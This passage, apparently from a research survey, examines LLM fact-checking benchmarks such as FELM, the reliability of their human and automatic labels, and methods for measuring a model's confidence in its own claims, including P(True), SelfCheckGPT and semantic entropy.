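Xie and colleagues kept the answers whole to preserve their context. Their version of FELM-WK has 184 items, 99 true and 85 false. *PASS-FC* (Zhuang, 2025) describes 532 "sub-claims" in its version, but its table lists 360 true and 147 false, a total of 507. About 28% of the items in Zhuang's version are false, compared with 46% in Xie and colleagues' version, so scores from the two are not comparable. Researchers have still compared them. For example, Zhuang's main results give PASS-FC 68.2 on FELM-WK and FIRE 70.0, on a scale that averages performance on true and false items. FIRE's figure matches the one that Xie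 and colleagues obtained on whole answers, while PASS-FC judged the shorter pieces.

Using a search engine helped FIRE, running on GPT-4o, find false claims in FacTool-QA. It flagged 71% of them with search and 54% without. On FELM-WK, search made almost no difference, with 54% flagged with search and 55% without. Xie and colleagues suggest that this is because FELM-WK consists mainly of common knowledge, which a large model has already learned. The smaller GPT-4o-mini gained a little from search, going from 36% to 44%. The truth of these claims depends on outside sources, but a judge that learned from those sources in training may not need to consult them again. FELM-WK is therefore a reasonable test of closed-book self-assessment but a weak test of finding evidence.

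Xie and colleagues also examined by hand 66 FELM-WK items that their system had misjudged. Twelve were not claims, and another 11 were unclear, ambiguous or subjective. One of the twelve was just the name "Elvis Presley". A name can be a complete answer, but a reader may need to see the question to check it.

### What professional fact-checkers do differently

Fact-checkers spend much of their effort deciding what to check. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, interviewed professionals from 24 organisations working in 50 countries. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (2021) reports that these professionals named selecting claims and monitoring harmful content among their main challenges. FELM's annotators didn't have to choose what to check, because they labelled every sentence.

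The annotators of *Factcheck-Bench* rated how important each claim was to the answer, but they put only 32 of the 678 claims in the lowest category. Wang and colleagues assumed that someone who asks a question wants to know whether every factual claim in the answer is true. That is sensible for a single answer, but a newsroom that watches thousands of posts has to leave most of them unchecked.

Choosing suspicious claims also changes the mix of true and false claims. AVeriTeC is a dataset of claims that fact-checking organisations had already investigated. Of the 500 that Zhuang used, 61% were refuted and 24% supported. A judge that labels most claims false would do well there and badly on FELM-WK, where most segments are true.

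The remaining 15% of those AVeriTeC claims are labeled "not enough evidence" or "conflicting evidence/cherrypicking". Cherry-picking covers claims that are misleading because of what they leave out. Suppose a minister says that unemployment fell last month, without mentioning that it had risen in each of the previous eleven. The figure may be right, but a fact-checker would object to the impression it gives. *AIC CTU@FEVER 8* (2025) describes a program for checking real-world claims, in which a language model writes up to ten questions about a claim and answers them from supplied sources. The model then rates how well each of the four verdicts fits, from 1 to 5, and picks the likeliest.

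FELM has no label for claims that are true but misleading, or for claims that are still in dispute, though some of its claims seem to need one. Seven of the 66 failures that Xie and colleagues examined involved debatable matters. They give the example of a claim that Japanese immigrants brought fortune cookies to San Francisco around 1900, which is debatable because the cookies' origin is disputed.

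*RealFactBench* (2025), another test of fact-checking, allows the verdict "unknown" when there is no evidence either way. Its comparison of benchmarks lists FELM as synthetic data that does not consist of real-world facts. ChatGPT did write FELM's answers, but the classification is a little harsh because Chen and colleagues didn't plant the errors, and many of the answers are about real people and events.

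New events create a bigger difference. A fact-checker may have to judge a statement on the day someone makes it, before anyone has published reliable evidence. Searches often don't settle such claims, and fact-checkers may then look for an expert to interview. A closed-book model can't ask anyone, and its knowledge stops at the end of its training data.

Even for older facts, a checker has to know what date a claim refers to. Zhuang gives the example that the United States has 94 operating nuclear reactors, which was true in 2024 but false in the summer of 2023, when there were 93. FELM doesn't record when ChatGPT gave each answer, so Zhuang used the FELM paper's publication date as the cutoff for evidence. PASS-FC normally attaches a date to each claim before searching. When Zhuang removed this step, accuracy on FELM-WK with GPT-4o-mini fell from 70.0% to 68.4%.

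Most of the fact-checkers Full Fact interviewed did not expect tools to automate the verdict in the foreseeable future. Some thought the work needs intuition and creativity that no program could have. The interviews predate ChatGPT, so they are better evidence of how fact-checkers see their job than of what models can do now.

### Misconceptions and false premises

FELM-WK is also unusual because its TruthfulQA questions concentrate on beliefs that many people hold. Fact-checkers correct popular myths, but they also deal with misquoted speeches and invented statistics. Popular beliefs may be harder or easier for a model to judge than an obscure detail such as a senator's law school. A model that has read a myth thousands of times may repeat it and then confirm it. But there are usually web pages that debunk a well-known myth, and the model may have read those too. We can't tell from FELM-WK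 alone how well a model would judge its claims about less famous subjects.

Some of FELM's errors also come from the user's question. When a user asked whether to worry that New Year's Day 2023 fell on Friday the 13th, ChatGPT replied that there was no reason to be worried about "the fact" that it fell on the 13th. The reply's main point is reassurance, which is hard to call false. The error is in its assumption about the date, so a program that extracts only the main point would miss it.

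Errors like this are probably a minority in the world-knowledge part. *OpenFactCheck* lists FELM-WK as a test for missing or false knowledge, and *Factcheck-Bench* as a test for both that and accepting false premises. The judge may not need any evidence to catch such errors, since New Year's Day is never the 13th of the month.

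## How far can the labels be trusted?

A model loses credit in these tests whenever its verdict differs from the human label, even if the label is wrong. Two people independently labelled every segment of FELM, so we can see how often careful annotators disagree. Chen and colleagues report that the two agreed on 91.3% of all segments but only 81.5% of the world-knowledge segments, the lowest of the five domains.

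### Agreement beyond chance

Two annotators would sometimes agree even if they chose their labels at random. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. FELM's final labels mark 147 of the 532 world-knowledge segments (27.6%) as errors. If both annotators marked that share as errors at random, they would both say "error" for 7.6% of the segments (0.276²) and both say "correct" for 52.4% (0.724²). Chance agreement is therefore about 60%. Observed agreement is 81.5%, so kappa is (0.815 − 0.600) ÷ (1 − 0.600), or about 0.54. The table shows the same calculation for the other domains.

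| Domain | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 81.5% | 60.0% | 0.54 |
| Science and technology | 87.7% | 74.8% | 0.51 |
| Reasoning | 94.5% | 75.3% | 0.78 |
| Mathematics | 94.2% | 67.6% | 0.82 |
| Writing and recommendation | 96.6% | 72.0% | 0.88 |

Science does slightly worse than world knowledge on this measure because it has fewer errors, so annotators agree more often by chance. Annotators had to search for evidence in both domains. They agreed much more often when they could work out the answer themselves, or when there was little to check, as in much of the writing domain.

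The annotators agreed on 81.5% of the world-knowledge segments and disagreed on about 98. If each annotator marked 147 segments as errors, both marked about 98 of the same segments, and each marked about 49 that the other accepted. In that case, when one annotator flagged an error, the other agreed only about two-thirds of the time.

These figures describe the labels before the annotators discussed their disagreements with a reviewer, so the final labels are probably better. Discussion helps when one annotator found a page that the other missed, but not when both missed it. Chen and colleagues sampled 100 references and judged them all reliable, but this check doesn't measure how often both annotators missed a page. It is also compatible with about 3% of the links being unreliable.

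For the Japanese dataset in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, two more people relabeled 50 finished claims, and all the labels agreed for 94% of them. But these two people received the passage that the first annotators had relied on, so the check tested how well the annotators had read their evidence, not whether they had found the right evidence.

### What wrong labels do to a score

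If 5% of FELM's world-knowledge labels were wrong at random, a perfect judge would get an F1 of about 91% for detecting errors. About 7 of the 147 false segments would be labelled "correct", and about 19 of the 385 true ones would be labelled "error". The judge would flag all 147 false segments, and 140 of those flags would match the labels, so its error precision (the share of its flags that count as right) would be 95%. Those 140 would be among 159 segments labelled "error", so its error recall (the share of labelled errors that it flags) would be 88%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two.

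If 10% of the labels were wrong, the same judge would get 90% precision, 77% recall and an F1 of 83%. Recall falls more than precision because most segments are true, so if true and false segments are mislabeled at the same rate, more true segments are labeled false than false segments are labeled true.

Real labeling mistakes are unlikely to be random. If a false claim sounds right to the annotators, it may also sound right to the model, and the test then marks the model right for accepting the claim and wrong for noticing the error. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) reports that the existing human explanations in a dataset of summaries often left out errors. The researchers had a language model suggest as many further errors as it could, and people reviewed the suggestions. The number of recorded errors rose by 31%, from 1,627 to 2,131. These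 errors were departures from a supplied text, so the figure doesn't carry over to FELM, but it shows how much people can miss even with the source in front of them.

### Why careful people disagree

Some claims are too vague for a single right answer. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, collected 159 ambiguous examples from fact-checking datasets and sorted them by cause. In 38% the document gave incomplete or indirect information, such as a surname where the claim has a full name. In 30% the wording had more than one meaning, and in 20% the verdict depended on knowledge from outside the document. For example, an article might say "United" where the claim says "Red Devils", and an annotator who doesn't know that both are names for Manchester United may reject a claim that others would accept. Another 10% involved rounding, such as whether 1,000.3 supports "1,000".

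A third label for unclear cases doesn't necessarily help. *MUCH* (2025), a multilingual dataset of claims, at first allowed a neutral label, but that label caused most of the disagreements between annotators. *MUCH* then dropped it and had every claim annotated again as true or false. Removing a neutral label can raise agreement without making any claim clearer.

Claims that have lost their context cause more trouble, and can be wrongly labeled either true or false. In *DnDScore* (2024), adding context to extracted claims often changed the verdict from false to true, and about half of the claims that changed in this way had a name in place of a pronoun. Verdicts changed from true to false only 3.26% of the time. Liu and colleagues had found instead that completing claims left fewer supported and more contradicted. The two results are compatible, because naming the person in a true claim makes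 it easier to confirm, while restoring a condition or a comparison adds a detail that may be wrong.

#### Facts that change

A correct label can also become wrong over time. In the nuclear-power example that Chen and colleagues show their judges, a world total of 440 operating reactors counts as an error because a reference page lists 410 operable ones as of May 2023. A judge with newer information could reject a figure that was correct when the annotators checked it.

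*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* compares its dataset with 14 others, including FELM, and only its own records the date for which its labels hold. For example, the claim that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money is labelled "refuted" as of 15 February 2026, and a change of policy could reverse that. The answers to 46% of the dataset's questions can change over time. When the researchers told six models the date, scores moved by up to 6 points out of 100, a statistically significant change for three of the models. FELM's world-knowledge labels probably go out of date more slowly, since many of them concern history and old misconceptions, but a newer model may still lose credit for knowing about something that has changed since 2023.

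#### Evidence that nobody found

Annotators of the Japanese dataset could not settle 29% of the claims. They had an average of more than nine web pages per claim, and only two claims had none, so the problem was mostly that the pages didn't answer the question. FELM's annotators had no label for unsettled claims, so when their search failed, they had to decide whether the lack of evidence made a claim false.

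The choice of source matters even more when a program does the labelling. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* used VeriScore, an automatic fact-checker, on biographies by a small Llama model. VeriScore found support for an average of 35% of the claims in a biography when it searched the web, but for only 14% of the same claims when its only evidence was the subject's Wikipedia page.

#### Different ways to split a sentence

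The list of claims to be labeled can also change from run to run. When the same researchers ran VeriScore twice on the same answers, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the answers. It also extracted song titles on their own as claims and counted two nearly identical statements that a woman was a community leader as two supported facts.

Splitting claims more finely doesn't reliably improve the verdicts. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) cites earlier work in which the gain depended on the text's length and the verifier's strength. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) tested splitting on real-world claims, with human-annotated evidence for each part. Splitting improved the verdict on the whole claim when each part had its own evidence and a reliable label. When the evidence was coarse and the labels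 were noisy, splitting made no difference or made the verdict worse, since a wrong verdict on one part can make the verdict on the whole claim wrong.

Splitting text too little also causes errors. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, a recurring error was to accept a statement with several parts when the evidence supported only some of them. FELM's human labels partly avoid this problem because they are attached to fixed segments of text, which don't change with how a judge splits them.

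### Automatic labels compared with human ones

Automatic labelling is cheap. *MUCH* used GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to label about 34,000 claims for roughly $50. At the Japanese dataset's price per claim, the same money would pay for about seven. Agreement between automatic and human labels varies with the labelling program and the text.

Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *FaStfact*, compared their own automatic checker with four older methods. They had four models answer 100 questions, ran FaStfact on the 400 answers, and had ten annotators correct both its list of claims and its verdicts. The score combines two quantities. Let S be the number of supported claims, N the number of unsupported ones, and K′ the number of claims that, according to the annotators, the answer contains:

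precision = S ÷ (S + N)

recall = 2 ÷ (1 + e^(γ|S − K′|))

score = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Recall is 1 when S equals K′, and it drops if a program finds too few supported claims or too many. The constant γ sets how quickly it drops. Since K′ includes the false claims, errors in an answer lower both precision and recall, so the score isn't simply the percentage of true claims.

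| Method | Score | Difference from human score |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 0.792 | |
| FaStfact | 0.780 | −0.012 |
| VeriScore | 0.899 | +0.107 |
| ExpertQA | 0.919 | +0.127 |
| SAFE | 0.960 | +0.168 |
| FacTool | 0.987 | +0.195 |

The older programs make the answers look too accurate. Recall can't exceed 1, so a score of 0.987 requires precision of at least 97%. By the same reasoning, SAFE's precision must have been at least 92%. The annotators found support for only about 76% of the claims, so these two programs must have accepted many claims that the annotators did not.

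The lists of claims are probably part of the reason. Wan and colleagues examined 57 claims that SAFE had extracted from one answer about kinds of knowledge and found fault with 39. Some were empty, such as the claim that the implications "are significant". Others repeated each other, such as the claims that a priori knowledge is justified using reason and that it is justified using logic. Repetition raises a score only if true claims are repeated more than false ones, which is plausible because answers tend to repeat general points that are seldom wrong. But the lists can't be the whole explanation. FacTool was strict on FELM's world-knowledge segments, rejecting many true ones, so its behaviour must also depend on the text and on the model that runs it.

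FaStfact's close match with the annotators is weaker evidence of its accuracy than it seems. The annotators started from its output and left about 87% of its claims unchanged, which favours it over the other programs. Its errors also partly cancel out in the overall score, because it scored biographies too high (0.677, against a human score of 0.522) and a set of open-ended questions too low (0.774, against 0.889). Across the five sources of questions, the average gap was about 0.07, six times the difference between the overall scores.

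Missing evidence can push automatic scores the other way. Older programs often read only the short snippets in search results, which averaged 24 words, while FaStfact retrieves whole pages. Wan and colleagues cite a claim that the global smartphone market grew 27% annually from 2010 to 2015. VeriScore's snippets didn't contain enough evidence to judge it. FaStfact found a table in which sales rose from 297 million to 1,424 million phones, and it rejected the claim because growth had varied from year to year. That reason is weak, since "annually" could mean an average, but the verdict was right because the average was about 37%.

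*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found that VeriScore erred in this stricter direction. Two of its authors labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. They agreed on 78% of the claims they both labelled, with a kappa of 0.50, close to FELM's figure for world knowledge. Where they agreed, they confirmed 97% of the claims VeriScore had accepted but only 65% of its rejections. At those rates, a reported score of 35% would mean that about 57% of claims were actually supported. This correction is rough because it omits the claims on which the two disagreed.

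VeriScore's scores were thus too high in one study and too low in the other. The small Llama model's answers contained many more unsupported claims than those of the models that Wan and colleagues tested, and a program that wrongly rejects claims distorts the score more when it rejects most of them. FaStfact's score also depends on the number of claims, whereas the two authors checked only individual verdicts.

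Automatic labels can also share the errors of the model being tested. To save time, FaStfact first asks a model for a verdict from memory and searches only if the model isn't confident enough. Without human correction, a test built on such labels would partly compare two judgments made from memory. If both models had learned the same false claim, the test would count the tested model's error as a correct judgment.

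### Rechecking the human labels

Seo and colleagues found their ambiguous examples during an audit of 1,749 items from 14 datasets. Each item has a document, a statement and a human label for whether the document supports the statement. Four language models judged every item, and at least one of them disagreed with the label on 40% of the items. Three more checks by language models kept only the disagreements with complete and coherent reasoning, which left 344 items. Two people then examined each one.

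The label was wrong in 117 cases, the model was wrong in 68, and 159 were ambiguous, so 6.7% of the whole collection had a wrong label and 9.1% had no clear one. Seo and colleagues warn against applying these rates to the original datasets, because they had already removed many unclear statements, had balanced the labels and did not inspect every item. The 14 datasets included *Factcheck-Bench*, under its earlier name Factcheck-GPT, but not FELM. Of the 100 items taken from *Factcheck-Bench*, 8 were ambiguous.

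The group of supported statements grew from 872 to 897 even though the audit also removed ambiguous items, so the corrections must have moved more statements into that group than out of it. Annotators had more often missed support than seen support that wasn't there, which fits the pattern in VeriScore's verdicts. If the same is true of world-knowledge labels, some of the claims labeled as errors that a model fails to flag are actually correct.

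Cleaning the data changed the ranking of the models. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second place to fifth among nine, although its score rose from 73.4 to 81.2. OpenAI's o1 moved from third place to second, and its score rose from 72.7 to 85.4. However, the audit may have favoured models like o1. People checked a label only if at least one of four strong language models disagreed with it, so a wrong label that all four accepted stayed in the data. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking, but other models trained on similar text may share their mistakes.

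## How is a model asked whether its own claim is true?

After people label an answer, researchers compare the label with the model's own verdict. To get that verdict, they can ask the model which claims are false, measure the probability it gives to the word "true", or ask how confident it is. They can also have it answer the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. These methods can give different verdicts on the same claim.

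The examples below again use ChatGPT's false claim that Barbara Liskov was the first woman to receive a PhD in computer science, at Stanford in 1968. The annotator named Mary Kenneth Keller instead.

### Asking for a list of errors

In FELM, the judge receives the user's question and the whole answer, cut into numbered segments. Chen and colleagues instruct it to reply with the numbers of the segments with factual errors, or with "ALL_CORRECT" if there are none. If segment 1 is the false claim about Liskov and the rest is right, the correct reply is "1". Chen and colleagues don't tell the judge who wrote the answer. The judges were ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the open model Vicuna-33B. ChatGPT wrote all the answers, so only its verdicts are self-assessments.

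The judge rates every segment of an answer in one reply, which takes fewer model calls than rating each segment separately. However, the judge sees each segment next to the others, and Dhuliawala and colleagues found that a model corrects its mistakes less well when its draft is in the context. The prompt also contains a worked example, an answer about nuclear reactors, in which both segments are wrong. This could make the judge more likely to label segments wrong, although 72% of the world-knowledge segments are correct. In the version of the prompt that lists atomic claims, three of the example's eight claims are wrong, which is closer to the real proportion.

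Another version tells the judge to write its reasoning before the list of numbers. It might write that Keller received her PhD in 1965 and then flag the claim about Liskov. But the instructions ask for reasoning only about segments with errors, so the judge has to pick out a segment as possibly wrong before it starts to reason about it. Chen and colleagues also limited replies to 100 tokens for error detection. The reasoning in their example takes up more than half of that, so a judge with several errors to explain could run out of space before listing the segment numbers.

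The researchers also tried a majority vote. In the main tests, they set the temperature, which controls the randomness of each word choice, to zero, so the model always picked the likeliest word. For the vote, they let the replies vary, collected nine from ChatGPT with reasoning, and took the majority verdict. ChatGPT then caught 5 of the 147 false world-knowledge segments, up from 2.

Taking a majority vote over repeated runs favors the verdict the judge gives most often, so it doesn't help catch errors that the judge misses in most runs. Suppose a judge flags the claim about Liskov in 60% of its runs, and the runs are independent. A majority of nine runs will then flag it about 73% of the time. If the judge flags it in only 20% of runs, a majority will do so about 2% of the time.

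Two further versions of the prompt supply evidence, one as text from the annotators' sources and the other as links alone. Even a link can reveal the answer, so a judge given only links may not be relying on its memory alone. The link for the claim about Liskov, for example, contains Mary Kenneth Keller's name.

### Reading the probability of "true"

A yes-or-no verdict doesn't show how close the decision was. To measure P(True), Kadavath and colleagues gave a model the question, a proposed answer such as "Barbara Liskov", and two options, (A) True and (B) False. The prompt stopped where the model had to choose, and they read the probability of each option:

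P(True) = probability of "(A)", given the question, the proposed answer and the options

To generate each token, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and turns the scores into probabilities. If z(A) is the score of option A, the probability of A is e^z(A) divided by the sum of e^z over the whole vocabulary. A model that gives "true" a probability of 0.7 would answer "true" if asked for a plain verdict on the claim about Liskov. A cautious user who checks every claim below 0.9 would still check this one.

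In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested four models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The tasks were trivia, arithmetic, school maths problems, programming, and guessing the last word of a passage, so only the trivia questions tested anything like world knowledge. Larger models were better at judging their own answers. Answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were correct much more often than answers in general, and this difference grew with model size. The researchers concluded that the models were getting better at judging answers faster than they were getting better at producing them.

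Without worked examples, P(True) stayed close to 50% for typical answers and was poorly calibrated. A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers it rates as 80% likely to be true are correct. Twenty worked examples made the probabilities much better calibrated, but did less to help the models tell right answers from wrong ones. Models of every size were also better at judging the answers of smaller models, probably because a small model's mistakes are more obvious.

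Showing the model some of its other answers helped too. For the claim about Liskov, the model might be shown five attempts, three naming Liskov, one Keller and one Grace Hopper, and then asked whether "Barbara Liskov" is true. The list would supply the correct name, Keller, even if the model would not have produced it while judging. This improved results on all the short-answer tasks, but helped less with programming and maths, where the answers are long.

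#### Chatbots and the "ownership" of an answer

Most of these experiments used base models, which have learned only to predict text. Developers train chatbots further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Kadavath and colleagues briefly tested models trained this way and found them badly calibrated, though flattening the probabilities with a temperature of 2.5 largely fixed this on three tests.

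More recent models have the same problem. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and chat versions of six open models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. It measured P(True) separately for each of the four options. For Gemma 3 4B, the average gap between P(True) and the share of correct answers was 2 percentage points in the base version and 65 in the chat version. Only a quarter of the options were correct, so a model certain that every option was true would have had a gap of 75. For Llama 3.1 8B, the gap rose only from 19 points to 23.

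A chat transcript marks which messages come from the user and which from the model, whereas the models that Kadavath and colleagues tested could not tell their own words from anyone else's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues tested the same answers in both the model's message and the user's. On average, P(True) was 15.8 points higher when the answer appeared as the model's own. The difference was 18.1 points when they asked for a percentage instead, and 26.8 when they asked for a phrase between "very low" and "very high". The models had not generated any of these answers, so the difference came entirely from where the text appeared.

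They therefore recommend presenting a model's answer as if the user had written it. FELM's prompts already do something similar by introducing the answer as material from the person asking. The advice may help less with ordinary answers than it did on this test. Three-quarters of the options were wrong, so lowering the model's confidence in all of them would have brought that confidence closer to the truth. For stated percentages, the calibration gap shrank by 17.9 points, almost exactly as much as the confidence did. If most of the claims were true, as in FELM, the same reduction could make a model underconfident.

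### Asking for a number

Researchers can't see the word probabilities of many commercial models, so they often ask for a confidence score in the reply. If asked how sure it is about Liskov on a scale from 0 to 100, a model might write "95". The model generates this score as text, and its habits in writing numbers can affect the score.

Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models to answer questions and give their confidence as a whole number from 0 to 100. The questions came from MMLU, TruthfulQA and a set of school maths problems. No model used more than 28 of the 101 values, and each model's three most common numbers made up at least 78% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 100 for 68% of the questions, and 79% of those answers were correct. GPT-5.2 gave 95 most often, and 85% of those answers were correct.

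If a model gives two-thirds of its claims the same confidence score of 100, no cut-off can separate the true claims in that group from the false ones. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports an extreme case in which chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave almost the highest possible confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they were right or wrong.

Asking for confidence on a scale from 0 to 20 instead of the usual scale helps a little. Dai and Wang measured how much of the available information about correctness the confidence scores captured, where 1 means all of it. GPT-5.2's result rose from 0.92 to 0.95, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.74 to 0.79. A scale from 0 to 5 was too coarse and gave worse results. When the lowest allowed value was 60, the models still chose numbers near the top instead of spreading their replies over the new range. A reply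 of "95" therefore partly reflects which numbers the model tends to write.

Models' stated confidence also changes too little with difficulty. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) includes a task that counts an estimate as correct if it is within a set number of years of the truth. With a generous margin of 20 years, the models were underconfident, stating 80.5% confidence on average when the actual probability of being right was 92.0%. Overconfidence grew as the margin shrank. Models that reason before answering gave more varied confidence scores, 61.1% of which were multiples of five, compared with 91.4% for the other chat models.

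Some of the distortion arises inside the model. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces much of it to a small group of components that raise the stated confidence whether or not the answer is correct. Adjusting only ten of them improved calibration considerably.

### Comparing several answers

Instead of asking for a judgment, researchers can have the model answer again and see whether it repeats the claim. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, reasoned that a model that knows a fact will keep stating it, while invented details will vary. Their method needs only the model's text:

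1. Take the answer to check, which the model wrote at temperature zero.
2. Have the model answer the same prompt 20 more times at temperature 1, so that the answers can differ.
3. For each sentence of the first answer and each new answer, ask a language model whether the new answer supports the sentence.
4. Count "yes" as 0, "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and average the results.

Suppose 12 of the 20 new answers support the sentence about Liskov, 7 don't, and one reply is unclear. The score is (7 + 0.5) ÷ 20, or 0.375, where 0 means complete agreement and 1 means no agreement. The language model in step 3 only compares two texts and doesn't judge whether the claim is true, so it could do this well without any information about Keller.

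A "no" can mean that a new answer contradicts the sentence or that it only leaves something out. One new answer might name Keller, which contradicts the sentence, and another might name Liskov but omit the true detail about Stanford. Both would count against the sentence. A variant of SelfCheckGPT partly avoids this problem by using a smaller program trained to tell whether one text implies or contradicts another. It ignores the "neutral" category and compares only the scores for implication and contradiction.

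The other three variants compare wording, have a program answer quiz questions from each text, or count words. The simplest version of word counting looks for the word in a sentence that occurs least often across all the answers. If "1968" appeared only once, the sentence about Liskov would look suspicious. Word counting takes the least computation, and it worked surprisingly well on the 238 GPT-3 articles, mostly about people, that Manakul and colleagues tested it on.

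Those articles had about eight sentences each, so checking one with yes-or-no questions took 20 new articles and about 160 questions. But when ChatGPT answered the questions, four new articles gave results almost as close to the human ratings as 20 did.

A sentence-level score doesn't show which part of the sentence is doubtful. *FactSelfCheck* (Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues, 2026) divides the text into three-part facts, such as "Barbara Liskov – received PhD from – Stanford University", and checks each one against the model's other answers to the same prompt. A program could then remove a doubtful claim from a sentence and keep the rest. Correcting answers with these scores increased their factual content by 35.5%, compared with 10.6% with SelfCheckGPT's sentence-level scores.

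#### Semantic entropy

Two answers can use different words and mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, group answers by meaning before they measure how much the answers vary. They take ten answers to a question and put two in the same group if each implies the other. "Barbara Liskov" and "It was Dr Liskov" would go together, because the question supplies the rest of the meaning. They use GPT-3.5 to make these comparisons. The probability of a group is the total probability of the answers in it, and the uncertainty is the entropy of the groups:

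semantic entropy = −Σ p(group) × log p(group)

If the model's word probabilities aren't available, the share of answers in each group can be used instead. Suppose six of ten answers name Liskov, three name Keller and one names Hopper. The entropy is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.90. It would be 0 if all ten named the same person, and about 2.30 if each named someone different.

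This number describes the question more than the claim. It is 0.90 whether the model's final answer was Liskov or Keller, so a user can tell from it that the answer is unreliable, but not which name to prefer. A question with many right answers, such as a request to name any computer scientist, would also score high even if every answer were correct. The method can also group answers wrongly. In one example from Farquhar and colleagues, some answers gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 and others as 1 October 1998, and the method treated these as different meanings and wrongly marked the answer as unreliable.

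Longer texts need an extra step, because a model that rewrites a biography may begin with the person's family one time and their career the next, and the facts would seem to vary when only their order had changed. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 claims. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 answered each question three times. The researchers measured the entropy of the three answers and the original claim together, then averaged it over the claim's questions.

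### Two methods from 2026

A model can repeat the same false story across independent drafts. *IUQ* (Fan, Duan and Xu, 2026) describes a model that gets a historical figure's profession wrong and then invents a whole life to match. Its other drafts contain much the same life, so comparing them reveals little wrong. When the researchers ask only about the person's profession, in a separate session, the model's answers vary.

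Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification therefore combines agreement between drafts with separate questioning. The model splits its draft into claims and writes up to three questions about each. It answers every question several times without seeing the draft, and then estimates how far these answers contradict the draft up to that point. A contradiction early in the text also raises the uncertainty of later claims, but less so the further away they are. This makes sense for biographies, where a wrong profession leads to errors in much of what follows. The method adds little for a one-sentence answer like the one about Liskov, because the separate question would be almost the same as the user's.

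For biographies, GPT-4o's separate answers contradicted its drafts by about 7% on average, compared with about 32% for a Mistral model. For a set of prompts on better-known topics, the figures were 3% and 9%. The models estimated these percentages themselves, so any mistakes they made in comparing the texts affect the figures.

In *Clustered Self-Assessment*, Cao, Kojima and colleagues (2026) again rely on the model's own judgment, but give it alternatives to choose from. They collect several answers, group them by meaning and turn the groups into a multiple-choice question. For the Liskov example, the options might be (A) Barbara Liskov, (B) Mary Kenneth Keller and (C) None of the above. The confidence score for the original answer is the probability the model gives to option A, calculated from the logits in the same way as P(True).

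This method can reject the most common answer. If eight of ten answers name Liskov, SelfCheckGPT will mostly support that answer, but the model may still prefer Keller when shown both names. Grouping equivalent answers matters because "Liskov" and "Dr Barbara Liskov" would split the probability if they were separate options, making the model look less confident than it is. Two extra answers were enough for good results, while some older methods needed sixteen.

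Models may not choose "none of the above" often enough when every other answer is wrong. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced an option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the above", accuracy fell sharply, and even their largest model tended not to choose it. Worked examples didn't fix this. Those models date from 2022, and newer ones may be better. Cao and colleagues used base versions of the Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models, so the good calibration they found may not carry over to the chat versions.

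### Errors that a model repeats

If all of a model's answers name Liskov, methods that compare answers find no disagreement. SelfCheckGPT gives a score of 0, the semantic entropy is 0, and the multiple-choice question offers only Liskov and "None of the above". Separate questioning doesn't help either if the model gives the same name every time. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They designed their method for what they call confabulations, errors that change with chance details of how the model produces an answer, and they exclude errors learned from training data, such as common misconceptions. FELM's many TruthfulQA questions are about such misconceptions, so this is a serious weakness for that kind of test.

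Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue more generally that methods based on agreement measure only whether a model is consistent with itself, which does not guarantee that its claims about the world are true. They include P(True) in this criticism because it also depends on what the model already believes. They recommend checking claims against outside evidence or training on labelled examples.

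The criticism is weaker for P(True). A model can repeat a false answer every time and still reject it when asked directly, as GPT-4 did with John P. Hale's law school. The paper's data also suggest that the methods detect different things. Chen, Da and colleagues took the 10% of questions that each method rated most uncertain for one Qwen model. Of the questions selected by semantic entropy or P(True), 8% were selected by both. With lists of 100 questions out of 1,000, that is about 15 shared questions, compared with 10 expected by chance. Using both methods might therefore catch more errors, but such a small overlap could also mean that one of them is mostly noise.

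### What each method needs

| Method | What it uses | Work involved |
|---|---|---|
| FELM's list of errors | text | one reply per answer |
| Majority vote | text | nine replies per answer |
| P(True) | word probabilities | one token per claim |
| Stated confidence | text | one short reply per claim |
| SelfCheckGPT, yes-or-no version | text | 20 new answers, then 20 questions per sentence |
| Semantic entropy | word probabilities, or text alone | ten answers per question, then comparisons between them |
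| Interrogative Uncertainty Quantification | text | several new drafts, then up to three questions per claim with several answers each |
| Clustered Self-Assessment | word probabilities and a program that compares meanings | two to eight new answers, then one token |

Asking for a list of errors is cheap. Chen and colleagues spent $22.04 on ChatGPT's verdicts, including prompt testing, and $132.30 on GPT-4's. Methods that need many samples cost much more per answer, which matters most to a company that wants to check every reply as it is sent.

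### When the user takes a side

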